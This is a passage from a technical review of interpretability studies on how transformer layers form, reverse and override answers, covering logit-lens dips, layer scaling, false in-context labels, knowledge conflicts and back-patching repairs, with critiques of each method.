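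| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

In Qwen2.5 the increase appears at 3 billion parameters and persists in the larger models. Each t-statistic compares one pair of models over the same 278 items, so even a large one shows only that those two models differ on these items, not that instruction tuning in general has this effect. If we count each generation of models as one training recipe, the table covers four recipes, of which two enlarge the dip, one shrinks it slightly, and one has no clear effect.

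The results also depend on the task. Deng built 200 further pairs that test who did what to whom. An invented example of such a pair is "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". For Qwen2.5-7B, the transplant dip was 0.16 on the original pairs and 0.47 on these role-binding pairs. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.05 and 0.29, so Llama's near-zero dip is specific to the first task.

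*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) provides independent evidence from 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. One task asks for the capital of a country or US state. The wrong candidate is the largest city in 42 items, such as Chicago for Illinois, and a weaker rival in 20, such as Marseille for France. When the wrong candidate was the largest city, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured it in earlier layers and the capital in later ones. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the largest city throughout, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 favoured the capital throughout.

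The "change of mind" score measures how far the margin recovers from its lowest point below zero, counting the recovery only up to zero. It can therefore be positive even when the output is wrong, as long as the output is less wrong than the middle layers were. The score was highest in mid-sized models. This doesn't contradict the growth of the dip in Qwen2.5, because that series ends at 32 billion parameters. The score was generally higher for items with a strong rival, but not for sentences that go against gender stereotypes or for logical arguments with implausible conclusions.

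Hu and colleagues found similar patterns with the tuned lens on the models that had one. But they measured the margin within a single prompt, so a preference for common words doesn't cancel as it does in Deng's pairs. The name of a state's largest city is often a more common word than the name of its capital, and common words dominate early tuned-lens predictions. "Chicago" may therefore lead in the middle layers as a default, before the model has worked out an answer.

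### Scaling down the last layers

A dip followed by a right output doesn't show that the last layers were needed. Deng tested this by multiplying everything the last 15 percent of the layers add to the residual stream by a factor α of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0:

final state = state at 85% depth + α × (contributions of the last 15% of layers)

Accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the original pairs, it fell from 98 to 95 percent at α = 0. Deng then split the items into thirds by the size of their dip in the intact model and counted how many had their result reversed. On the original pairs, 11.0 percent of the items with the largest dips reversed, and none of those with the smallest dips did. On role binding, the rates were 29.3 and 3.4 percent. For Llama-3-8B, they were 6.7 and 0 percent.

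Deng takes this as causal confirmation of late rescue, but at α = 0 much of the relation follows from the definitions. With nothing added after 85 percent depth, the output is the logit-lens reading at that depth, so an item flips if the lens difference there has the wrong sign. Deng looks for the dip between 25 and 90 percent depth, so every item that flips has a dip by definition. At α = 0.5 or 0.25 the output no longer equals that reading, but it still contains the whole state at 85 percent depth and only a fraction of what later layers normally add. Measuring the dip only up to, say, 70 percent depth would remove most of this circularity.

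The small loss of accuracy is also evidence against a correction in the last layers. If only 3 percent of the pairs are lost when the last 15 percent of the layers add nothing, nearly all the others already had the right sign by that point. The invented museum pair would also keep its right answer, despite its dip of 0.6, if its difference stays positive from 80 to 85 percent depth, because layers before the cut had already reversed the dip. The commit layers lie on average at 55 to 59 percent of the depth in Qwen2.5-32B and at 34 percent in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, so the typical reversal happens nearer the middle of the network than the end.

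Scaling down the later layers also can't show whether they actively respond to the error or just outvote it, because Deng changed what the later layers contribute but not the error itself. Deng also did not scale down an equally large band of middle layers, which would show whether items with large dips depend on the last layers in particular. Even a result specific to late layers would not show that they correct errors in general, since *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that zeroing later layers improves accuracy after false examples in the prompt.

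### Compression, dropped layers and pruning

Deng also damaged the models in ways that resemble how developers shrink them. Low-rank compression kept only the strongest components of a weight matrix. Block dropping removed whole layers and passed the state on unchanged. Structured pruning removed the half of an MLP's channels with the smallest weights. Quantization stored all the weights in fewer bits. In each case, Deng measured the dip on the intact model.

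| Damage | Layers | Do items with larger dips flip more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank compression, original pairs | Late | Yes, 3 to 7 times as often |
| Low-rank compression, original pairs | Middle | No clear relation (p = 0.14 to 0.20) |
| Low-rank compression, role binding, Qwen2.5-3B | Middle | Yes, rank correlation 0.33 |
| Block dropping | Late | Yes, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B |
| Block dropping | Middle | Deng ran it but gives no result |
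| Structured pruning | Middle | Yes, in both models (p = 0.011 and 0.042) |
| Quantization | All | No |

The first two rows are the best evidence for a role specific to the late layers. They come from two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that a relation is absent, and Deng doesn't test whether the late effect is larger than the middle one. Compressing the late layers is less circular than setting α to zero, because the compressed layers still compute something.

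In the block-dropping experiment, the average dip was about three times as large for items that flipped as for the others (1.22 versus 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.94 versus 0.62 in Llama-3-8B). But Deng dropped 12.5 percent of the layers, and if these were the last ones, the damaged model's output is just another logit-lens reading, taken at 87.5 percent depth.

The Llama figures also show that the logit-lens dip is the one that predicts which items fail. Most items survived, and their average dip was 0.62, close to the 0.72 that the logit lens gives for this model and far from the 0.023 that the transplant gives. By the transplant, Deng's own causal measure, Llama's middle states hardly favour the wrong answer on this task, so the lens dip mostly reflects something other than a wrong preference that later layers had to overcome.

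If the dip marked dependence on a rescue in the late layers, damage to the middle layers should not flip items with large dips more often than others, but on role binding, pruning the middle layers does. The same happened on 96 more natural role-binding stories, where Deng scored whole answer phrases instead of single words. In Qwen2.5-7B, late compression flipped 46 percent of the items with large dips and 8 percent of those with small ones, while pruning in the middle flipped 54 and 21 percent. The rescue account would be harder to refute if it also held that middle damage deepens the initial error until the late layers can no longer overcome it, because both late and middle damage would then support it, and only damage that flipped items regardless of dip size could count against it.

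### Whether items with large dips are simply fragile

Some items may have both a large dip and a weak final answer because they are hard for the model. Suppose one pair has a dip of 0.1 and a final difference of 5, and another has a dip of 0.6 and a final difference of 1. Damage that lowers every final difference by 2 flips the answer only for the second pair. The dip would correctly predict this flip, even though no late layer was correcting an earlier error.

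Other evidence makes this plausible. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer after which a model's top answer to a question stops changing with how late in training the model settled on its answer to that question. In Pythia-12B, questions settled in later layers also tended to be learned later in training. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks for which they give figures, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66 under the tuned lens.

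The obvious check is to compare items with equal final margins but different dips. Deng doesn't do this for compression, block dropping, pruning or the scaling test, and compares the two predictors directly only for quantization. There, the final margin's rank correlation with failure was −0.30 to −0.35, while the dip's was only +0.06 to +0.12.

This comparison is also the best argument against the fragility reading. If the dip only reflected a weak final answer, it should predict quantization failures about as well as the margin does. It doesn't, so the dip must contain some other information. Deng also found almost no correlation (about 0.08) between an item's dip and how often its answer changed when extra text preceded the prompt, though only in the smallest model.

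However, several of the quantization tests could hardly have detected a relation. With the crudest 3-bit version, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 46 percent where guessing gives 50, so the failures were close to random and no property of the items could have predicted them. With 4-bit versions closer to those used in practice, only 1 to 4 of about 270 items failed. A better-made 3-bit version, which kept 87 to 89 percent accuracy, is more informative. The dip probably measures something besides a weak final answer, but how much it improves predictions of structural failures will remain unknown until someone holds the final margin fixed.

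### Training the dip away

Deng also fine-tuned models to reduce the dip. One version learned only to give the right output. Another had the same data and an added penalty whenever the logit lens showed a margin in the wrong direction between 30 and 85 percent depth. Because this penalty could teach a model to satisfy the lens without changing anything else, Deng measured the results again with the transplant. For Qwen2.5-7B, on 240 new items with no vocabulary in common with the training set, the results were:

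| | Before fine-tuning | Output only | With dip penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip, by transplant | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy, intact model | 96.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy after middle compression | 69.6% | 87.2% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after late compression | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

The penalty cut the dip by 70 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers is therefore not a necessary step towards the right answer on this task. Two models with nearly the same outputs can also differ greatly in how much their middle layers favour the wrong answer, which supports Deng's warning that output tests alone can miss internal differences.

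After middle compression, the penalised version also did better than the output-only version in all three training runs, and clearly so in two. It is less certain that the smaller dip caused the improvement. The penalty trains the middle layers to hold the right answer in a form that the output matrix can read, which may protect that answer from compression for reasons unrelated to any rescue. Across five training recipes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, smaller final dips mostly went with better accuracy after compression, but the recipe with the largest dip (0.66) kept 88.7 percent, while the recipe with the next largest (0.56) kept only 85.0 percent.

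Compressing the late layers tests the late-rescue account more directly, and the result goes against it. Training on outputs alone raised the dip from 0.230 to 0.378. If a larger dip meant that the model relied more on its late layers, compressing them should have done more harm after this training. Instead, accuracy after late compression rose from 93.8 to 99.9 percent. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning also widened the final margins, so it took more damage to change the answer, but Deng reports only accuracy for these runs, not margins.

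## When the middle layers hold the right answer and the output is wrong

In some runs, the middle layers favour the right answer but the model outputs a wrong one. For example, the right answer might lead by 1 in the middle layers, and the later layers might then shift the margin by −3, leaving it behind by 2. Researchers have called this overthinking, overprocessing, override and suppression. Most of the evidence is a right reading in the middle layers and a wrong one at the end. That doesn't establish that late layers cancel a decision the model had already made, as these names suggest, because the middle reading may reflect information that a researcher can decode but the model never used.

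### False examples in the prompt

*Overthinking the Truth* gave an early detailed account of this pattern in 2023. It tested 11 models on 14 datasets, using classification tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence. Each prompt gave up to 40 worked examples, followed by a new item to classify. The example labels were either all correct or consistently wrong, for instance with every positive sentence labelled "negative". The study used the logit lens to read the top-ranked label at each layer.

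In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after right and wrong examples. It then split, and for a given model it split at the same depth on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two. From there on, accuracy tended to rise after right examples and fall after wrong ones. The researchers also set the contributions of the late layers to zero, or only those of the late attention or the late MLPs. These are the average accuracies in percent:

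| Model and examples | Full model | Late layers zeroed | Late attention zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, right | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Zeroing the late layers, like Deng's scaling test at α = 0, only repeats a logit-lens reading, here at layer 16 for GPT-J. Still, a gain of 10 points means that at least 10 items in 100 had the right label at layer 16 and the wrong one at the output. In the other two models, the gains of 2.7 and 0.9 points are small compared with standard errors of about 1.5.

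The split between attention and MLPs is more informative, because it led the researchers to particular heads. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and used a toy task to pick the five strongest in GPT-J. Zeroing these five closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, averaged over the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, whereas random sets of five averaged −0.04. At least part of the override here therefore comes from late heads copying the false label from the examples, though the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

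The model may not be making a mistake, since the false labels are consistent and a model that adopts them is following its prompt. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", accuracy still fell in the late layers, but stopping early no longer beat guessing. The middle layers therefore seem to do better because they use the labels' ordinary meaning, which the late layers replace with the pattern in the examples.

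### Decodable answers that never led

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. Unlike the logit lens, it can find an answer along any direction, so its success is weaker evidence that the model uses the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer's state in trials where the model had just answered wrongly. In one condition, the probe found the right value 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. No later layer could have overridden the answer, because the probe was reading the last one. Finding the right answer with a probe at layer 15 therefore doesn't prove that later layers caused a wrong output.

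The correct answer can be easier to decode from a model's activations when its output is wrong than when it is right. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared lists of one repeated token, which some models miscount, with lists of different tokens, which they count correctly. In the middle and late layers, a linear probe recovered the count more precisely from the lists of repeated tokens. The wrong number became the stable top answer only 85 to 93 percent of the way through the layers.

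Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, explain such failures without any override by later layers. They asked factual questions and called an answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. For a question about a birthplace, the right city only has to outscore the decoy cities, not the whole vocabulary, so a readable answer may never have been the leading one. They attribute the wrong output to the final state giving the right token too little support compared with its strongest rival. When they raised that support to the median level of successful runs, the first token came out right for most failures in most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The edit raises the right token's logit by construction, and Ruscio and Thompson note that it does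 not identify what caused the original error.

### Available answers and ready answers

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, combined two readings of the same state to distinguish an answer that a probe can find from one that the model can use. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 24,300 short Python programs from six families. Each prompt contains a program whose result is a single digit, followed by a comment that asks for the value, and stops just before the digit. Most of the detailed results come from the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

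The first reading uses a linear probe, trained separately for each layer on other programs. The probe classifies a layer's state as one of the ten digits or as indicating no single digit. If it picks the right digit, the answer counts as available at that layer.

For the second reading, Chen and colleagues use a transplant like the one Deng used for the dip. They copy the last position's state into a run that includes the closing question but not the program. If the remaining layers then favour the right digit, the answer was ready in the copied state.

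The bare question already favours some digits, especially 1, and its most probable digit is typically about 15 times as probable as its least probable one. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract this preference:

corrected logit = logit with the inserted state − logit for the bare question

As an invented example, suppose the right answer is 7. The bare question gives "1" a logit of 5.0 and "7" a logit of 2.5, and the inserted state changes them to 5.5 and 4.5. The corrected values are the increases, 0.5 and 2.0. The state counts as ready for 7 because it raises the right digit's logit more than the others, even though the model would still answer 1.

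In another test, Chen and colleagues inserted states into a nearly identical question and took the model's top token from the whole vocabulary, without subtracting anything. The token was right for 3 to 18 percent of the states from before the first ready layer, depending on the task and layer, and for 20 to 44 percent of those from the first ready layer. The rise supports the idea that something changes at that layer, but most states that met the definition of readiness did not produce the right answer.

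Two landmarks summarise each run. One is the first layer where the probe is right, and the other is the first layer where both readings are right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B they are 10.7 layers apart on average, a phase that Chen and colleagues call brewing. They then sort the runs into four outcomes. A run is resolved if it reaches the second landmark and the output is right, and overprocessed if it reaches it and the output is wrong. Runs that never reach it are misresolved if the second reading settles on one digit in the last quarter of the layers, with an average probability of at least 0.5, and unresolved otherwise. The shares for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent, are:

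| Task | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditions | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loops written out line by line | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

The table leaves out the 0.1 to 5.9 percent of runs in which the probe never found the answer. Which failure becomes more common depends on how the program gets harder. When the arithmetic grew from two steps to four, the overprocessed share rose from 25.4 to 47.5 percent. When function calls went from one level to three, the unresolved share rose instead, from 19.1 to 57.4 percent.

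The second column's figures, 14 to 36 percent of these runs, probably overstate how often the model had a usable right answer and lost it, partly because the readings have to be right together at only one layer. With ten possible digits and 28 layers, some runs will meet this condition by accident. When Chen and colleagues required three layers in a row, only 74.6 percent of the runs that had counted as ready still did, but they report that the overprocessed share remained substantial.

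The other reason is the subtraction, whose effect is easiest to isolate at the last layer. If the inserted state comes from that layer, no layers remain to run, and the logits before subtraction are exactly those of the original output. Yet among runs that gave the right output without ever becoming ready, the second reading gave the right digit at the last layer in only 28.4 percent of cases. This disagreement must come from the subtraction and from how the reading scores tokens that aren't digits. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers depend on the program text, which the second run lacks, but the missing text can't affect the result when no layers remain to run.

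The same arithmetic can cause runs to be classed as overprocessed. In the invented example, the model favours 1 throughout, but the run counts as having been ready for 7. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without subtraction and found that availability still came before readiness in all 16 models. The outcome shares shifted, but Chen and colleagues don't report by how much.

### Reinserting an earlier state from the same run

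Chen and colleagues also tested whether the ready state in an overprocessed run could still lead to the right answer. They took the state from the first ready layer and put it back into the same run 2, 4 or 6 layers later, keeping the original prompt. Replacing the later state outright corrected 10.4 percent of the outputs on average, and rescaling the earlier state to the later one's length first raised this to 31.5 percent. Blending worked best:

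blended state = 0.7 × later state + 0.3 × earlier state

The later state is the earlier one plus the sum C of everything the layers in between have added. The blend is therefore

blended state = earlier state + 0.7 × C

so blending turns down the layers in between by 30 percent, and outright replacement removes their contributions at that position. The reinsertion is in effect a scaling experiment on the layers just after the first ready one. The results for the blend, in percent, were:

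| Task | Corrected, 2 layers later | 4 layers later | 6 layers later | Right runs still right, 2 layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 67.3 | 41.3 | 35.1 | 96.0 |
| Arithmetic | 39.6 | 29.2 | 22.2 | 60.0 |
| Conditions | 52.2 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 92.0 |
| Nested function calls | 36.7 | 36.2 | 20.0 | 70.8 |
| Loops | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 68.0 |
| Loops written out | 44.9 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 76.0 |

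The average recovery falls from 47.8 percent at a distance of two layers to about 35 percent at four and 26 percent at six. At longer distances, the blend reduces the contribution of more layers, including more useful ones.

The last column shows what the intervention does to runs that were already right. Chen and colleagues note that these stay more accurate than the overprocessed runs after the intervention, which they take as evidence against a general correcting effect. But the right runs started at 100 percent accuracy and the overprocessed runs at zero, so the intervention could only lower the first figure and raise the second. A better measure is how many right outputs it spoiled. In arithmetic, the blend spoiled 40 percent of the right outputs and corrected about 40 percent of the wrong ones. These figures are rough because each task had at most 50 overprocessed and 25 resolved runs.

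The layers just after the first ready layer therefore contribute to many of the errors, but also to many right answers. Chen and colleagues don't report controls that blend in a state from a different program or turn down an equal number of layers elsewhere, so some of the recovery could come from any disturbance large enough to change a weakly favored wrong answer.

They used the same blend on unresolved runs, taking the state from the first available layer and inserting it four layers before the end. This corrected 22 to 38 percent of outputs, and 84 to 100 percent of resolved runs stayed correct. The first available layer is usually in the first fifth of the network, so the blend reduces the contribution of most layers by 30 percent. The few layers after the insertion normalise their input and add about as much as before, but to a smaller sum, which gives them up to 1.4 times their usual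 weight. Some of the corrections may come from this extra weight rather than from an answer in the early state.

Chen and colleagues examined 112 overprocessed runs with the logit lens. In 28 of them, the output wasn't a digit. In 82 of the other 84, they could identify the layer after which the wrong digit stayed ahead, and in 65 of these it was among the last six layers. They then removed the part of attention's output at that layer that favoured the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected 13.4 percent of the 82 outputs. Doing the same to the MLP corrected 15.9 percent, and removing a random direction corrected none. Because these edits raise the right digit's margin by construction, the failures are more informative than the corrections. More than four fifths of the outputs stayed wrong after either edit, so the wrong digit's lead does not seem to depend on one component. The lead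 comes mostly from attention in the Qwen2.5 base models and mostly from the MLPs in the Llama models. The term "late rewrite" therefore describes when the preference changes, and the mechanism may vary from model to model.

### Examples that all carry the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used a more extreme version of the false examples from 2023. Each prompt contained eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description that fit a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored "dog" above "cat" on at most 12 percent of these prompts, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the example labels were balanced.

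Liu used the logit lens to track the answer through the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, accuracy was close to 100 percent with both the all-cat examples and the balanced labels. It then dropped to 0 by layer 14 with the all-cat examples and ended at 49 percent with the balanced labels. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it.

However, all the scored items describe dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" whatever the description would also reach 100 percent. This is a serious possibility because the apparent right answers also disappear with balanced labels, where accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Liu argues that using the same lens in both conditions cancels its bias. That is true of the difference between the conditions, but the claim that the model had found the right answer rests on the 100 percent itself. Reading the same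 layers on descriptions of cats would show whether they distinguish the two animals.

The stronger evidence comes from activation patching in Pythia-1B. Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced labels into the all-cat run on the same item. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4 percent, but the printed averages give slightly less:

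(0.431 − 0.048) / (0.443 − 0.048) = 0.383 / 0.395 ≈ 97.0%

The likely reason is that Liu computed a ratio for each item and averaged the ratios, leaving out 3 of 400 cases where the denominator was close to zero. The difference is small compared with the 95 percent interval of 84 to 112 percent. More importantly, full recovery would only bring the probability to 0.443. In the main comparison, Pythia-1B preferred "dog" on just 56 percent of the items with balanced labels. The patch thus removes the influence of the one-sided labels, but it does not bring out a right answer already present in the middle layers.

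These three layers matter in particular, since recovery averaged only 18 percent across all 560 possible sets of three. The heads within them are less specific. Zeroing those that most favoured "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and also lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the five most effective layers recovered 89 percent. Three of those layers (7, 9 and 10) come before the lens reading starts to fall, so the cause begins earlier than the apparent override. When the examples have varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42 to 67 percent of the probability on those labels and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". They seem to treat the example labels as the list of permitted answers, which is a reasonable way to read such a prompt.

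### Memorised facts against the prompt

In a knowledge conflict, the prompt contains a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and the task is to answer from the passage. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) examined 500 such cases with the logit lens. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the output. It lost first place in the middle or later layers in 154 cases and only at the last step in 128. Ma and colleagues call this parametric suppression because they think deep MLP layers overwrite the passage's evidence with memorised facts.

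The count shows only that the right answer ranked first at a middle layer but not at the output. The answer is usually a word in the passage, and it isn't clear how many other words from the passage also rank first for a layer or two. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may be legitimate steps in reasoning.

The 128 last-step cases are especially uncertain. The lens, as Ma and colleagues write it, applies the output matrix without the final normalisation, so some answers may change at the last step only because the model then normalises the state. Ruscio and Thompson made a related error in an earlier version of their work by normalising the final state twice. The top token then matched the model's own in only 16 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100 percent after the fix.

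Ma and colleagues did not separately test the hypothesis that MLPs cause the change. Their method picks a likely answer from the passage, finds every MLP layer that lowers this answer's logit, and cancels the part of the layer's output that lowers it. By construction, this directly raises the answer's logit, whatever the reason the layer lowered it. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in Chinchilla can lower a leading token's logit even without a conflict, so a negative contribution is not evidence of a memorised fact.

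Ma and colleagues' method makes models follow the passage more often. On NQ-Swap, a benchmark of direct contradictions, it raised Llama-3-8B's share of exact answers from 60.7 to 79.3 percent. But an existing method that only compares the output logits with and without the passage reached 80.1 percent without changing any layer. Ma and colleagues' method did better on average over six benchmarks (68.5 versus 66.6 percent), but these results are weak evidence about which layers caused the error, because a method that works only on the output gives a similar improvement.

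Other work gives the hypothesis some support. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier research that traces errors to both attention heads that fail to keep information from the context and MLPs that inject memorised facts. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that process images, where attention favours what the image shows and MLPs favour what the model has learned. However, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work showed that heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. A component that suppresses the right answer in one prompt may therefore support it in a similar one.

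## Repairing a failing run by inserting a better state

Chen and colleagues moved an earlier state of a failing run forward by a few layers, which added no new information and only reduced what the layers in between had contributed. Other repair experiments take the state from a source that may hold better information, such as a later layer, a more successful run, another model, or a probe trained on the right answers. The remaining layers then receive a state they did not have in the original run, and the researcher records whether the output becomes correct.

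### Moving a later state to an earlier layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, introduced back-patching to find out why models fail questions that chain two facts. In one of their examples, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first fact links the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second links Lennon to Yoko Ono. For each of six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they collected 202 to 595 questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly on its own.

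Biran and colleagues first used Patchscopes to find where each step happens, by checking whether a copied state led the model to name Lennon or Ono. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge entity (here, Lennon) first became readable at the last token of the song title, on average at layer 7.7. The final answer became readable at the last word of the question, "is", on average at layer 16.9. They inferred from this order that a run may fail when the first step finishes late, because the second step then has to take place in layers that may not store the fact about Lennon's spouse, even if earlier layers do.

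Back-patching runs those earlier layers again on a state saved from a later layer. In a 32-layer model, a researcher could run the question once and save the state at "is" after layer 20. The researcher then runs the same question again, replaces the state at "is" after layer 5 with the saved one, and lets layers 6 to 32 continue. The state passes through 47 layers in total, including layers 6 to 20 twice. If the saved state already identifies Lennon, the early layers can now retrieve his spouse.

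The table gives the percentage of failed questions that back-patching repaired at each of the two positions, and the percentage for which Patchscopes could already decode the right answer at the last word.

| Model | Layers | Repaired at song title | Repaired at last word | Answer already readable at last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 32.4 | 36.1 | 33 |
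| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 65 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 52 |

Biran and colleagues take the repairs as strong support for their explanation, but their measurements only partly fit it. If they are right, the bridge entity should become readable later in failed runs than in successful ones. It did in four of the six models, by 0.2 to 3.0 layers, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it became readable slightly earlier. Pythia 6.9B also has the highest repair rate in the table, although a late bridge entity cannot explain its failures on average.

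Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the same repairs in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question at once, including facts for later steps, and that deeper attention layers then extract the answer. In their account, the model answers incorrectly if the early recall is too weak, and back-patching helps by supplying what the early layers failed to recall.

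Their main evidence comes from questions with up to four steps, where the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the first bridge entity. Among the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which both were readable, this happened in 37.2 percent of two-step, 46.0 percent of three-step and 69.8 percent of four-step questions. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes.

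The evidence is weaker for the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues used. On these, the average order is the expected one in both models that Liu and colleagues studied. In GPT-J, the average order is the expected one even for four-step questions, with the first bridge entity readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Liu and colleagues also note that text generated from early-layer states can be close to random and may name a common country or city by accident, which makes that entity seem to appear too early. When they kept only the tenth of the generated texts most similar to the question, the inversion remained in Llama's four-step questions, but under one version of the filter the gap was only 0.2 layers. They did not run back-patching experiments, so their account of back-patching is a reinterpretation.

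The last column of the table suggests that some repairs may have inserted a finished answer rather than let the model retry the second step. In a third to two thirds of the failed runs, the right answer was already readable at the last word, and the repair rates at that position are of similar size. The successful patches there also came mostly from upper layers, where the second step tends to be complete. One could test this by comparing repair rates for source states that contain only the bridge entity with those for states that already contain the answer.

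### When any successful patch counts

Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if at least one pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. This can turn a very unreliable intervention into a high success rate. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. In a 32-layer model, there are 496 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of repairing the answer, 39 percent of the questions would be repaired, which is about the rate for Llama 3 8B at the song title.

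The real attempts are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar states and patches between them tend to succeed or fail together. A random disturbance would also rarely make a model output exactly "Yoko Ono". The successes in Llama 2 13B also follow a pattern, since at the song title they came mostly from lower source layers, and patches into the higher target layers never worked. The calculation therefore shows how large the problem could be but doesn't measure how much of the result is luck. To measure that, one could repeat the whole search with states from unrelated questions and count successes in the same way, or choose a single pair of layers on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

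The same rule explains why back-patching appears to do no harm. Biran and colleagues report that all originally correct answers stayed correct, but they counted an answer as staying correct if it survived a patch between at least one pair of layers. A patch between neighbouring layers changes the state so little that nearly every correct answer should survive at least one, so the 100 percent figure doesn't show how many correct answers a particular patch would spoil. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical as it stands, because only some pairs work and one would have to know in advance which.

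Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted success the same way when they repaired two-step questions. In "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", the state at the end should identify Microsoft. They copied this state onto the word just before "the company" and blocked attention between the two parts, so that the model in effect had to complete "The current CEO of Microsoft". They tested this in Vicuna 13B on the 46 questions, out of 1,104, for which the model answered both steps correctly when asked them separately.

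The repair worked for 50 percent of the questions, compared with 19.57 percent for the plain prompt and 35.71 percent when the prompt also asked the model to think step by step. But each prompt had one attempt, while the patch counted as successful if any of 1,600 combinations of source and target layer worked. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. Its score of 35.71 percent cannot come from all 46 questions, since 16 successes would give 34.78 percent and 17 would give 36.96 percent. The results support only what Ghandeharioun and colleagues present, a proof of concept that relies on knowing how the questions were built.

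### States from a run that reasons step by step

A model that writes out its working solves many more arithmetic problems than one that has to answer at once. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether a single state from the written working, or chain of thought, can give this advantage to a run that answers directly. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of short word problems. In the source run, the model reasoned step by step. In the target run, they prompted the model to give only the final number, without showing its steps. They copied the state of one token from the source run onto the last position of the target prompt, at the same layer, and let the model generate text from there.

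Llama solved 8.7 percent of the problems when it had to answer directly and 84.6 percent with chain of thought. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that 99.5 percent were recoverable with patching in Llama and 99.7 percent in Qwen, where recoverable again means that at least one patch worked. They tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, so a chain of 150 tokens would give roughly 2,400 attempts in Llama.

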